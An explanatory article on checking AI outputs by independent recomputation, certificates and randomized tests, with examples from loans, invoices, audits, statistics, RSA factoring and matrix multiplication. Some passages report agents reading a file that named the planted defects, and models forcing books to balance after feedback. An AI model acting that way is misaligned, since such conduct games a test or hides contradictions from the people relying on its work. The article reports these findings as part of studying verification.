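# Independent recomputation as a check on AI outputs, and where it breaks down

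## What it means to recompute an AI's answer independently

Independent recomputation checks an AI system's output by using a second procedure to work out the same result, or the few figures in it that matter most, and comparing the two according to a rule. The answer passes if they match; otherwise, someone reviews it before anyone acts on it. The practice is far older than AI, as when a second clerk adds up the same column of figures, but it matters more now that language models produce more calculations, programs and proofs than people have time to read.

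A match between two procedures' answers is weaker evidence that the answer is correct when the procedures are more likely to make the same mistake. Most of the difficulty of independent recomputation comes from such shared mistakes.

### The parts of a check

Someone asks a language model for the monthly payment on a loan of $200,000 over 30 years at a fixed 4% interest, and the model answers $1,074. A few lines of ordinary code apply the standard formula

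M = P·i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

where P is the amount of the loan, i the monthly interest rate (0.04/12) and n the number of payments (360). The code returns $954.83. The figures are $119 a month apart, so the program holds the answer back. The wrong figure has an obvious origin. According to the CFPB's *Your mortgage calculator may be setting you up for a surprise*, a guide from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, this loan costs $955 a month at 4% and $1,074 at 5%. The model used the wrong rate.

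In this example, the model is the proposer, the AI system whose output needs checking. The key quantity is the monthly payment, because the borrower's decision depends on it. The specification defines a correct answer, here the level payment that clears the loan in 360 months. The code is the check path, and it checks only the payment, not any advice the model may have written around it. The comparator is the rule for deciding whether two results count as the same. A rule of "equal to the nearest dollar" would accept $955 against $954.83.

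Now suppose the model also reads the loan document and passes the interest rate to the code, but misreads 4% as 5%. The code receives 5% and returns $1,073.64, and the comparator finds a match. This is a false agreement, in which both paths produce the same wrong answer and no warning appears.

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a working system with the same parts, which checks figures that language models draw from company accounts. One question in the paper is about Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025. VeriFin treats the model's answer as untrusted and takes the formula from another source, such as the sums the company declares in its filing. It takes the inputs from the filing's machine-readable facts. Adding $34,550 million for research and development to $27,601 million for selling and administration gives $62,151 million. An answer passes if it differs from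 this total by no more than half a unit of the last digit the filing reports, which here is half a million dollars. If VeriFin cannot establish the formula or the inputs, it abstains.

On 600 questions about filings, with Qwen3-30B as the proposer, a language model acting as judge accepted 166 right answers and 87 wrong ones. VeriFin, checking the same answers, accepted 304 right ones and no wrong ones. The comparison favors VeriFin somewhat, because Hall and colleagues built the questions from the same declared sums that VeriFin can look up.

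### Recomputing, certifying and re-running

"Verification" can mean any of three procedures, which support quite different conclusions. The loan code does one of these, recomputing the answer from the inputs with a given method. It uses the proposer's answer only to compare the two results.

Checking a certificate leaves out most of the work of recomputing an answer. A certificate is extra information that comes with an answer and makes its correctness quick to test. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, explain the idea with greatest common divisors. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and supplies the integers 4 and −5 as a certificate. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4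 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so no common divisor can be larger. The checker doesn't have to search for a divisor, and the check is valid however the program found 18, even if the program is unreliable.

A checker can be much shorter than the algorithm whose answers it checks. LEDA, a software library, includes an algorithm that pairs up as many connected points of a network as possible. Its description and code take up 15 pages, and the checker for its answers fits on one. But short checkers can also be wrong. When Alkassar and colleagues set out to verify this one formally, they found that it never tested whether the paired points were connected in the network.

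Running the same model again on the same input supports a much narrower conclusion, that the output came from that model. A customer who uses a model over the internet cannot see whether the provider ran the advertised model or a cheaper one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) replays the provider's output through a trusted copy of the model with the same random seed and measures how far the two diverge. Exact repetition is hard because rounding varies between machines, but over 98% of the tokens (word fragments) match, and 300 tokens are enough to detect almost without error when a provider has compressed the model's weights to 4 bits.

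Cryptographic proofs establish the same kind of claim with greater certainty. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r), where the function F produces the output y from the committed weights W, the prompt x and the random seed r. The claim does not depend on whether y is true. If the committed model answers $1,074 to the loan question, the proof verifies, and a replay with the same seed gives $1,074 again. Song (2026) says in *FlashProve-Next* that his proofs leave several questions open, including whether the information that outside tools return to the model is true.

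Such proofs can still help check correctness indirectly. Someone who picks a second model because it differs from the proposer needs to know that the provider actually ran that model.

### How often two paths agree on a wrong answer

Suppose the proposer and the check path both answer a long run of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a payment fits a budget. The proposer is wrong with probability p1 and the check path with probability p2. The probability that both are wrong on the same question is

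p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))

where r is the error correlation: 0 if the errors are independent, positive if the two paths fail together more often than chance. The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged. Write 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The average of the product of two such variables equals the product of their averages plus their covariance, and the covariance is r times the two standard deviations, each of which has the form √(p(1 − p)).

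Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this identity to pairs of language models that judge the same claims. They count only errors on false claims, but the algebra is the same for errors over all answers, as here. They also give the upper limit on how often two paths are both wrong, min(p1, p2), which is the error rate of the better path.

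Suppose the proposer is wrong on 10% of questions and the check path on 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions and both are right on 85.5%, so they agree on 86%. About 0.6% of those agreed answers are wrong. If instead the check path is wrong only on questions the proposer also gets wrong, both are wrong on 5% and both are right on 90%. About 5.3% of the agreed answers are then wrong, roughly nine times the rate with independent errors. The table adds a case in between, with a correlation near the one Gorbett and colleagues measured between models.

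| Error correlation r | Both wrong | Paths agree | Agreed answers that are wrong | Check path's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 86.0% | 0.6% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 89.9% | 2.7% | 51% |
| 0.69 (full overlap) | 5.0% | 95.0% | 5.3% | 0% |

The correlation stops at about 0.69 because two paths with different error rates cannot fail on exactly the same questions. The rate of agreement rises down the table while the check gets worse, so a team that tracked only agreement would think the bottom row was the best. In that row, the check path alone, at 5% wrong, is slightly more accurate than the answers on which both paths agree, because the check path is right whenever the two disagree.

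How often both paths are wrong depends on the check path's error rate as well as the correlation between their errors, so a less correlated check isn't always better. If the proposer errs on 10% of questions, an independent check path that errs on 25% leaves both wrong on 2.5% of them, about the same as a check path that errs on 5% with a correlation of 0.3. But the independent path disagrees with the proposer on 30% of questions instead of 10%, and somebody has to look into each disagreement.

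The examples so far have used yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match. With numerical answers, two errors can differ. If the errors are independent, the chance that they match is the sum, over all wrong values v, of q1(v)·q2(v), where q1(v) is the share of the proposer's errors that equal v and q2(v) is the same share for the check path. With a single possible wrong value, the sum is 1. With a hundred equally likely wrong values, it is 1/100, and false agreement in the independent case above drops from 0.5% to 0.005%. About 6 in 100,000 agreed answers would then be wrong.

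Real errors are not spread so evenly. *FinVeriQA* (2026) reports a test of language models on financial arithmetic in which the small model Mistral-7B turned a fall of 9.44% into a rise of 6.83%, and earnings per share of 3.13 into 0.32. A second path would be unlikely to produce the same wrong figures by chance. But Ministral 3 8B dropped the minus sign on every change it got wrong, so −11.30 became 11.30. Two paths that both dropped the sign would give exactly the same wrong answer.

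The advantage of numbers also depends on choosing beforehand which number the comparator uses. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) studies AI agents that write research papers from a folder of results. A checker that searches the folder for any value close to the printed one does poorly, because the folder holds thousands of values and a wrong number is usually close to one of them.

### What can be independent of what

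Two ways of computing an answer are independent to the extent that they don't share sources of error, and they can share one source but not others.

The recomputation and the original answer may use different data. *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) describes a system in which tested code does all the financial arithmetic, and traces nearly every remaining wrong number to a step where a language model chose the formula, read the inputs or judged whether the question was ambiguous. The system's loan calculation stops if the interest rate is 1.0 or higher, so it rejects a rate of 6% entered as 6 instead of 0.06. But a language model supplies the rate, and a wrong value within the bounds passes, such as 0.05 instead of 0.04. VeriFin prevents many of these errors because it usually takes its inputs from the filed facts, regardless of the figures the model extracted.

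The two calculations may also use different methods on the same data. The check could simulate the loan instead of using the payment formula, starting from $200,000 and each month adding interest and subtracting the payment. At $954.83 a month, the balance ends within about a dollar of zero after 360 payments. At $1,074, it reaches zero in month 292, more than five years early. Comparing the two results would reveal a mistake in the formula, such as a wrong sign in the exponent, but not a misread interest rate, because both calculations would use it.

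Independence also depends on who writes the check. In PaperAnchor, the agent that types a number also writes a short recipe, a few lines of code that compute the number from the raw data. If the text has 84.8 and the recipe gives 81.84, the check reports the mismatch. But a misunderstanding goes into both the text and the recipe. In Nguyen and Bagci's example, a recipe that counts 14 data series passes even though the sentence means 12 distinct ones. Their partial remedy is to have the agent state in words what each recipe computes, so that a co-author or a second model can compare that description with the sentence.

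When both paths to an answer need a language model, the two models can at least differ in training. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a check of scientific papers in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which come from different developers, separately read a paper and list the numerical statements worth testing. Statements that only one model found go onto a separate list. A third model re-reads the statements that both found, and fixed code does the arithmetic. Models trained differently are less likely to misread a statement in the same way, but errors still correlate across model families.

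The two computations share a specification, even if everything else about them differs. Suppose the borrower wanted to know what she would have to pay each month. Both computations include only principal and interest and arrive at $955, which is wrong because she will also owe property tax and insurance. The CFPB warns that many mortgage calculators leave these out, and that a $200,000 apartment with $500 in monthly dues may cost as much per month as a $300,000 house without dues.

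Exact calculation gives no protection here. Ko and colleagues wrote 80 questions designed to have no single valid numerical answer, for example because an input was missing. A system that looked up formulas and ran code on them still returned a number for 48.8% of these questions. Adding staged checks of scope, inputs and ambiguity reduced this to 10.4%, but also made the system decline more answerable questions. Formal proof has the same weakness. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, uses the phrase "confidently wrong certificate" for a valid derivation that settles a different question from the one asked.

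Two people could each write a specification from the same request and compare the two, which would reveal some misreadings. But both specifications would still depend on the request, so if the borrower never mentioned taxes, both might leave them out.

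## Recalculating figures with ordinary code

Many of the figures a business relies on, such as invoice totals, sales tax, loan balances and the amount a customer may still borrow, follow from its records by a fixed rule. Ordinary code can recompute these figures almost instantly and gives the same result every time. A company can therefore have a language model read the documents, which come in too many layouts for fixed rules, and propose what to pay or record. Code then recomputes the key quantities from source records and blocks the transaction if the model's figures differ by more than a set tolerance.

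The value of recalculating an AI's figures with ordinary code depends mostly on where the code gets its inputs and who chose the formula, since the arithmetic is rarely the weak point.

### One invoice, step by step

An office orders 40 chairs at $85 each and 10 desks at $240 each. The supplier's invoice arrives as a scanned page, with a subtotal of $5,800, sales tax of $464 (8%) and a total of $6,264. A language model reads the page and fills in a payment form, but it swaps two digits and proposes to pay $6,624.

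*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes document checks for businesses, sets out steps that would catch this error. Code first searches the page for the proposed value. An exact match scores highest, and a match beside a label such as "Total:" also confirms what the number means. The proposed payment of $6,624 appears nowhere on the page. The code then checks that the line items sum to the subtotal, that the tax and total reconcile, and that the invoice date comes before the due date. Here the line items sum to 40 × 85 + 10 × 240 = $5,800, and adding 8% tax gives 5,800 × 1.08 = $6,264. The proposed payment is $360 too high, so the program holds it.

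Now suppose the model copies everything correctly, but the supplier delivered only 36 chairs and billed for 40. The model proposes $6,264, the code computes the same total, and the office pays it. The office owed only 36 × $85 + 10 × $240 = $5,460 plus tax, or $5,896.80, so it has overpaid by $367.20, slightly more than the error the code caught. The code missed this error because it took the number of chairs from the same incorrect invoice as the model.

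Accounts departments had a control for this, the three-way match, long before AI. Before paying, a clerk compares the purchase order, the warehouse's record of what arrived, and the invoice. If the order and invoice list 40 chairs but the warehouse record lists 36, the clerk holds the payment. The control works because someone at the warehouse counted the chairs. If that person had copied "40" from the delivery note, all three documents would match and the office would overpay.

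### Controls from auditing and banking

Auditors distinguish between checking a calculation and repeating a procedure. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, defines recalculation as "checking the mathematical accuracy of information" and reperformance as the auditor independently carrying out a procedure that company staff originally performed. An auditor who multiplies out the invoice lines is recalculating, while one who repeats the three-way match is reperforming and could discover that a clerk had skipped the comparison.

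Under the standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and an original document is more reliable than a scan. More evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so recalculating the chair invoice ten times from the same scan adds nothing to doing it once.

Auditors must also test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produced, or test the company's controls over it. A newer paragraph covers electronic information that a company received from outsiders and gives to the auditor, such as a supplier's invoice file. The auditor must find out where the file came from and how the company handled it, and must test either whether the company altered it or the controls meant to prevent alterations. According to the PCAOB (2025), the paragraph applies to fiscal years beginning on or after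 December 15, 2025, so it first covers many companies' 2026 accounts. These checks would not by themselves reveal the missing chairs, because the company passed on the supplier's file unchanged.

Many of the numbers banks depend on are harder to check because they are estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and no fixed rule gives the right value. A common control is to compare the estimates of the model in use with those of a challenger model, a second model that uses a different method or different data. The US supervisors' 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, called this kind of comparison benchmarking.

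Three agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still includes benchmarking against other models as an option where examining a model's theory is less practical. It also keeps "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts independent enough to stay objective and senior enough to get changes made. It calls for banks to consider risk across all their models together, since models that share data, assumptions or methods can go wrong at the same time, as can a main model and a challenger trained on the same loan records.

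Neither half of the invoice system would fall under the new guidance. The agencies excluded simple arithmetic and rule-based software from their definition of a model, and they left out generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. A bank that uses a language model to read loan files and ordinary code to recompute the payments must choose its own controls.

### Errors that recalculation has caught

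Recalculation works best when the inputs come from an authoritative record and the formula from a known rule. Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin, which checks answers against the figures companies file, on 12 combinations of answering model and question set, and it accepted no wrong answers in any of them. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach and tested it on 600 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 to questions about filed accounts. Of the 96 wrong numerical answers, the extended system rejected 94, accepted one and abstained on one. It also rejected 17 right answers, whereas a language model acting as judge rejected 247.

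Other tests also found that language models without code raise many false alarms. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) gave models 43 sets of consistent company accounts and 62 with a planted error, along with a checklist of relationships to test. In nine of the 14 complete runs, the model flagged 95% to 100% of the consistent accounts as wrong, which makes it useless as a checker in practice, however many errors it finds.

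Loan covenants are conditions that a borrower must keep, such as keeping its total debt below three times its yearly earnings. Lenders test them every quarter, so each formula can be reused. In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) trained small language models to translate a covenant into a formula, which a solver (a program that works out when a formula holds) then applied to the borrower's figures. A model with 7 billion parameters got 64.8% of the questions right when it read the clause and answered directly. After training, the same model reached 94.8% by writing formulas for the solver. Using a solver was not enough by itself, since the model scored only 53.2% when it wrote formulas without the training.

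Direct reading was least reliable in the cases that would matter most to a lender. A much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, answered 94.6% of questions correctly when the borrower was within a limit by 20%, but only 52.2% when the borrower was 1% to 5% past it. Hall and Eiers also used their formulas to check other models' analyses and caught between 95.6% and 99.7% of the errors.

In bookkeeping, code can separate mistakes in the entries from mistakes in adding them up. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses. Each model had to write the journal entries, which record the individual transactions, and then report a balance sheet. A fixed program posted the model's entries to a ledger and calculated the resulting balance sheet. DeepSeek Chat reported a correct balance sheet for 6.7%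 of the bundles, but its entries produced a correct one for 47.3%. Four of the six models had a gap of 26 to 41 percentage points between the two rates. For these models, it would be better to let the ledger produce the balance sheet than to ask the model for one and check it.

Medicine and psychology have used recalculation for longer. Hospitals that treat cancer with radiation often run a second program to recompute the dose that their planning software predicts. Task Group 219 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine issued guidelines on how to test these programs and how large a difference should prompt action. *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* (Kry et al., 2019) compared recalculation with the hospitals' usual check, in which staff deliver the planned beams to a detector. The hospitals had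 also irradiated a dummy head and neck with dose meters inside, which showed whether the treatment delivered an acceptable dose. Over 339 such tests, recalculation was about 12 times as sensitive to failures as the hospitals' own checks. Neither method was good at detecting modest errors.

The second program in that study used standard descriptions of the treatment machines instead of each hospital's own. This may explain part of its advantage, because a hospital's mistake in describing its machine would not carry over into the check.

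The program statcheck recalculates published statistics. Suppose a psychology paper reports "t(28) = 1.80, p = .04". The t value measures the size of an effect against the noise in the data, 28 reflects the size of the sample, and p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. The first two numbers determine the third. For the usual two-sided test, p should be .08, which is above the conventional .05 threshold for significance. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers that used such tests contained at least one p-value that did not match its other numbers, and one in eight contained an error that may have changed the conclusion. Because statcheck checks only the printed numbers, it cannot detect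 a mistake in the data behind them.

### Wrong inputs and wrong formulas

How much recalculation can help depends on what caused the errors. Guan and colleagues took 190 wrong answers from AI agents that had analyzed company filings and sorted them by the earliest cause of each error.

| Earliest cause of the wrong answer | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 | 76.3% |
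| Wrong definition, method or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Figures that are not comparable, such as different units | 8 | 4.2% |
| Wrong or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting identity | 2 | 1.1% |

One agent was asked how Walmart's operations abroad had performed and took its figures from the wrong income table. It reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Repeating the agent's calculation would give −8.9% again. The share of errors attributed to each cause is rough, because a single call to a language model assigned the cause of each error and nobody checked the labels. But the true share of arithmetic errors would have to be at least ten times higher before re-running the agents' calculations looked like an adequate check.

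Looking up the number in the source is not enough either. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) call a claim "right number, wrong account" when its value is correct but belongs to another company, concept, period, unit or scope. They judge the value and its meaning separately. According to Guan and colleagues, most of the failing claims in that audit passed the value check but failed on meaning.

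In FinVerify, a language model picks out quotations from the evidence and labels each figure with its period and unit. Code rejects any quotation that does not appear in the source. But if the model attaches the wrong year to a genuine quotation, the error can go undetected, and Guan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Guan and colleagues also ran FinVerify on the agents' 357 longer analyses, 190 of which were the wrong answers in the table. It accepted 90 analyses, 21 of them wrong, while a model judge accepted 275, 120 of them wrong. But FinVerify accepted only 69 of the 167 right answers, and rejected or abstained on the rest. A company using it would approve fewer wrong answers but would need people to review most of the right ones. The comparison has two weaknesses. Guan and colleagues had designed their checks around these same wrong answers, and the judge could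 not see the filing tables that FinVerify used.

Rules that audit clean scans well can fail on poor ones. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, generated a year of tax records for invented Brazilian companies, planted defects in them, and measured each auditing system by the fines it would expose the company to plus the cost of chasing false alarms. Their strongest set of fixed rules, working from text that software had read off the scans, lost an average of 108 reais per company-year when the scans were clean. The same rules lost 1,858 reais with mild noise and 4,937 with heavy noise. In a later round, Theodoro and Theodoro used a vision model only to transcribe each page and left all the auditing to the rules. This cost less in 54 company-years, and more in none, than having an AI agent audit alongside the rules. They describe that round as exploratory because one of its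 built-in checks failed.

Tests can also miss errors in a formula. Hall and Eiers used the solver to compare their generated formulas with reference formulas over every possible set of figures and dates. One in eight of the formulas that passed every test was wrong in some other case. For example, a formula that switches to a stricter debt limit a month late could pass if no test date fell in that month. A lender that reuses such a formula every quarter will get a wrong result whenever the untested case arises.

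The right formula can depend on information that the reported numbers don't include. If the psychologist in the earlier example had run a one-sided test, which tests for an effect in only one direction, the reported p-value of .04 would be right and the recalculated .08 would be wrong. Statcheck therefore searches the article for terms such as "one-tailed" before it reports an inconsistency.

### Judgments that no formula covers

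Some errors involve no wrong number. A company owner may book a family holiday as a business trip, and every total will still add up. In their first experiment, Theodoro and Theodoro put one such defect and one that a rule could detect, such as a duplicated entry, into each of 30 company-years. The rules caught 28 of the 30 rule-type defects but none of the others, because nobody had written rules for them. The better of the two main AI agents found about 58% of each kind.

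That agent could have run the rules itself, since they were among its tools. Instead, in 38% to 42% of their runs, the agents used up all 60 tool calls without reporting anything. Adding the better agent's findings to those of the rules would have cut the average loss from 9,140 reais to 5,073. This is a reason to run the rules automatically every time rather than leave the choice to the agent. The agents' own scores are probably too high, because they had access to a file that named the types of planted defects, and they had read it in most of the runs that Theodoro and Theodoro inspected.

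Adding an agent also helps less once the rules improve. On 60 new company-years, an agent working with stronger rules added 9 more correct findings and 123 false alarms.

Bookkeeping has a similar problem when source documents contradict each other. If an invoice and a bank statement can't both be right, a bookkeeper should report the conflict and not produce a balance sheet. Tumpati and colleagues included such cases, then gave three models feedback from the ledger and one chance to revise their work. The feedback listed the differences between the balance sheet a model had reported and the one its entries implied. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the share of contradictions that the models identified correctly fell by 17 points for Qwen 3 235B and by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. It also fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, though that could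 have been chance. Because the feedback was about totals that disagreed, it pushed the models to make them agree, even when they should have stopped. A company that monitored only whether its books balanced would have counted this as an improvement.

People have to make the judgments that code can't, and they need something specific to judge. In Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), an engineer describes clients who receive more than 2,500 words of AI-written documentation for an old program, skim the opening lines and decide it looks good. The engineer suggests listing the business rules the AI extracted and asking an expert to confirm or correct each one. The expert spends the same time, but the company gets a record of which rules were right and which were wrong.

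### Figures with no single right value

Recalculation requires one correct figure to compare with, which much statistical work lacks because competent analysts can measure the same thing in different ways. In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In a later study, 73 teams studying the same social policy question disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In another, estimates from 164 finance teams varied from team to team by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis.

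AI analysts disagree too. For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the one on referees. They specified in advance the quantity each analysis had to estimate and used another model to screen every run for faulty methods. About two-thirds of the runs passed, but on a question about television news and political views, the estimates from those runs still ranged from a negative effect to a positive one.

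The results also depended on the prompt. Some analysts received a prompt that called the hypothesis implausible, while others received one that openly encouraged them to search for supporting results. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The screening narrowed the gap but did not close it. Someone who wanted a particular answer could therefore run many analyses and keep one that would pass a check of its arithmetic and methods.

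In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for a fund that follows the S&P 500 share index and asked, among other questions, whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Both can be right because the price of a share rose over the period. The choice of measure accounted for 95% of the variation between agents, and agents that made the same choice got nearly identical results.

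A second program that also counts shares would confirm the fall almost exactly, but the match would hide the fact that the fall resulted from the choice to count shares. Using a different AI model might not reveal that choice either. Of 35 OpenAI agents that Gao and Xiao gave the same task, 34 counted shares. Two of those agents picked at random would almost always agree because they tend to make the same choice.

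After the Claude agents received written reviews from other AI agents, their estimates stayed about as far apart as before. When Gao and Xiao then showed them the five highest-rated reports, 87% of the agents that had measured in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured in shares switched to dollars. For a figure like this, someone has to specify the measure before the check runs or report the results under each reasonable measure.

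Gao and Xiao also tested how much a successful recalculation shows about published research. A team of AI agents re-derived the main estimates of ten papers from a management journal and matched all ten to within rounding. The agents then varied the analysis, using only alternatives that a separate agent had rated as valid. For two of the papers, none of these alternatives produced a statistically significant effect in the reported direction.

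## Answers that are cheaper to check than to find

Recomputing a figure usually takes about as much calculation as computing it the first time. That hardly matters for an invoice, but repeating a calculation that kept a thousand processors busy for ten days would occupy them for another ten. Some results of such large calculations can be checked with much less computation, because a correct result has a property that is easy to test.

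Answers are easier to check than to find mostly when the specification is precise enough for a computer to test. These checks can show almost beyond doubt whether an answer meets the specification, but they don't test anything the specification leaves out.

### Factoring a 270-digit number

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. RSA Security published a series of challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and offered cash prizes for factoring them. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit (270-digit) one, using the company's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the GPUs were otherwise idle. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*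 (Eisele, 2026), which is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running day and night.

Checking the result takes one multiplication. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, each 135 digits long. The schoolbook method needs 135 × 135 = 18,225 products of single digits, which a laptop finishes in well under a millisecond. A reader can check the last six digits by hand. The factors end in 557919 and 513489, and the product of those endings is 286,485,269,391. Its last six digits, 269391, match those of the challenge number.

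The check works however someone found the factors. Sixteen days earlier, Eric Lu had announced the factors of RSA-260, an 862-bit number. Scientific American reported that he gave almost no details of his method, apart from a remark about "good old paper and pencil" that may have been a joke. Anyone could still check his factors by multiplying them. *New RSA number factored* estimates that finding them was about as hard as guessing a 74-bit encryption key, which has about 19 billion trillion possible values.

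Multiplication does not show that the two factors are themselves prime, but there are fast tests for that too.

The gap between finding factors and checking them widens as the numbers grow. Multiplying the factors of a 2,048-bit number takes only about five times as many digit products as for RSA-896, but Ivezic considers factoring a number that size out of reach for conventional computers. Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard, so the gap reflects the best methods that people and AI systems have found so far.

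The same uncertainty affects a much larger class of problems, called NP. These are yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether a computer can also solve all of them quickly is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026.

### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

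For matrix multiplication, by contrast, there is a proof that checking an answer takes less computation than finding it. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To get one entry of the product AB, the schoolbook method multiplies each number in a row of A by the matching number in a column of B and adds up the results. For two matrices with n rows and n columns, this takes n³ multiplications.

Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024), in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, describe a situation that calls for a check. Alice has too little computing power to multiply two large matrices, so she sends them to Bob, who returns a matrix C. She wants to know whether C = AB without doing the multiplication herself. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to do this in the 1970s:

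1. Toss a coin for each of n positions to get a random vector r (a list of n numbers), with 0 for tails and 1 for heads.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r, which gives Cr.
4. Reject C if the two results differ. Otherwise, accept it or repeat with a new r.

Alice never computes AB. Each round takes three multiplications of a matrix by a vector, and each of those takes only about n² multiplications of numbers (Raskhodnikova, *Randomness in Computing*, 2022).

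Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Bob swaps the digits of 43 and returns a C with rows (19, 22) and (34, 50). There are four possible vectors r, all equally likely.

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | match |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 34) | mismatch |
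| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 50) | match |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 84) | mismatch |

The wrong matrix passes for two of the four vectors, so one round misses the error with probability 1/2. No wrong matrix of any size passes with a higher probability. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Entry i of Dr equals d·r_j + s, where s depends only on the other coin tosses. Once those tosses are fixed, the entry is s if r_j = 0 and s + d if r_j = 1. These two values differ, so at most one is zero, and the toss for r_j makes the entry nonzero with probability at least 1/2.

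A correct product always passes. If each round uses fresh coin tosses, a wrong product passes all k rounds with probability at most 1/2^k, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds.

For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications. One round of the check takes at most 3 × 10,000² = 300 million, so 20 rounds take at most 6 billion, or 0.6% as many. Recomputing a random sample of entries would take far more work. If only one of the 100 million entries were wrong, Alice would have to recompute half of them, using 500 billion multiplications, for an even chance of finding it.

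The test assumes that Bob cannot predict r. If he knew that Alice would use (0, 1), he could fill the first column of C with any numbers and still pass. Alice should therefore toss the coins after she receives C. Bennett and colleagues describe a long search for a non-random version that takes about n² steps for all matrices, but nobody had found one when they wrote.

The test also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, even a correct product may not match to the last digit, so the comparison needs a tolerance. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Mascagni, Ji and Li, 2017) replaces the random 0s and 1s with numbers drawn from a normal distribution and proposes this version as a way to detect faults in numerical computing.

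Many researchers used to expect that the best possible method of multiplying matrices would take barely more than n² operations, which would have left the test with little advantage. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the exponent is the smallest power of n that any method can reach, up to arbitrarily small margins. For large enough matrices, the n² test therefore takes fewer operations than any method of computing the product. Its advantage over the best possible method grows only as n^(1/4), which is 10 for n = 10,000.

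The paper also gives a minimum number of multiplications or divisions for computing the product at each size, n^(9/4)/2, which is 500 million for n = 10,000. Twenty rounds of coin tosses can take more than that. But Alice can get the same protection from a single round if she draws each number in r from the 1,048,576 whole numbers between 0 and 1,048,575. By the same argument as before, at most one of those values of r_j can hide the error. That round takes 300 million multiplications, which is below the minimum for computing the product.

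These limits matter more to theory than to practice. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm, but Maier expects no change to practical computing, where the alternatives to the test are much slower methods.

### Certificates for the best plan and for no plan

Freivalds' test needs only the answer from the proposer. Other answers are quick to check only if they come with a certificate, such as the two integers that confirmed a greatest common divisor. In *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (2011), Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues call an algorithm certifying if it supplies a certificate with every output.

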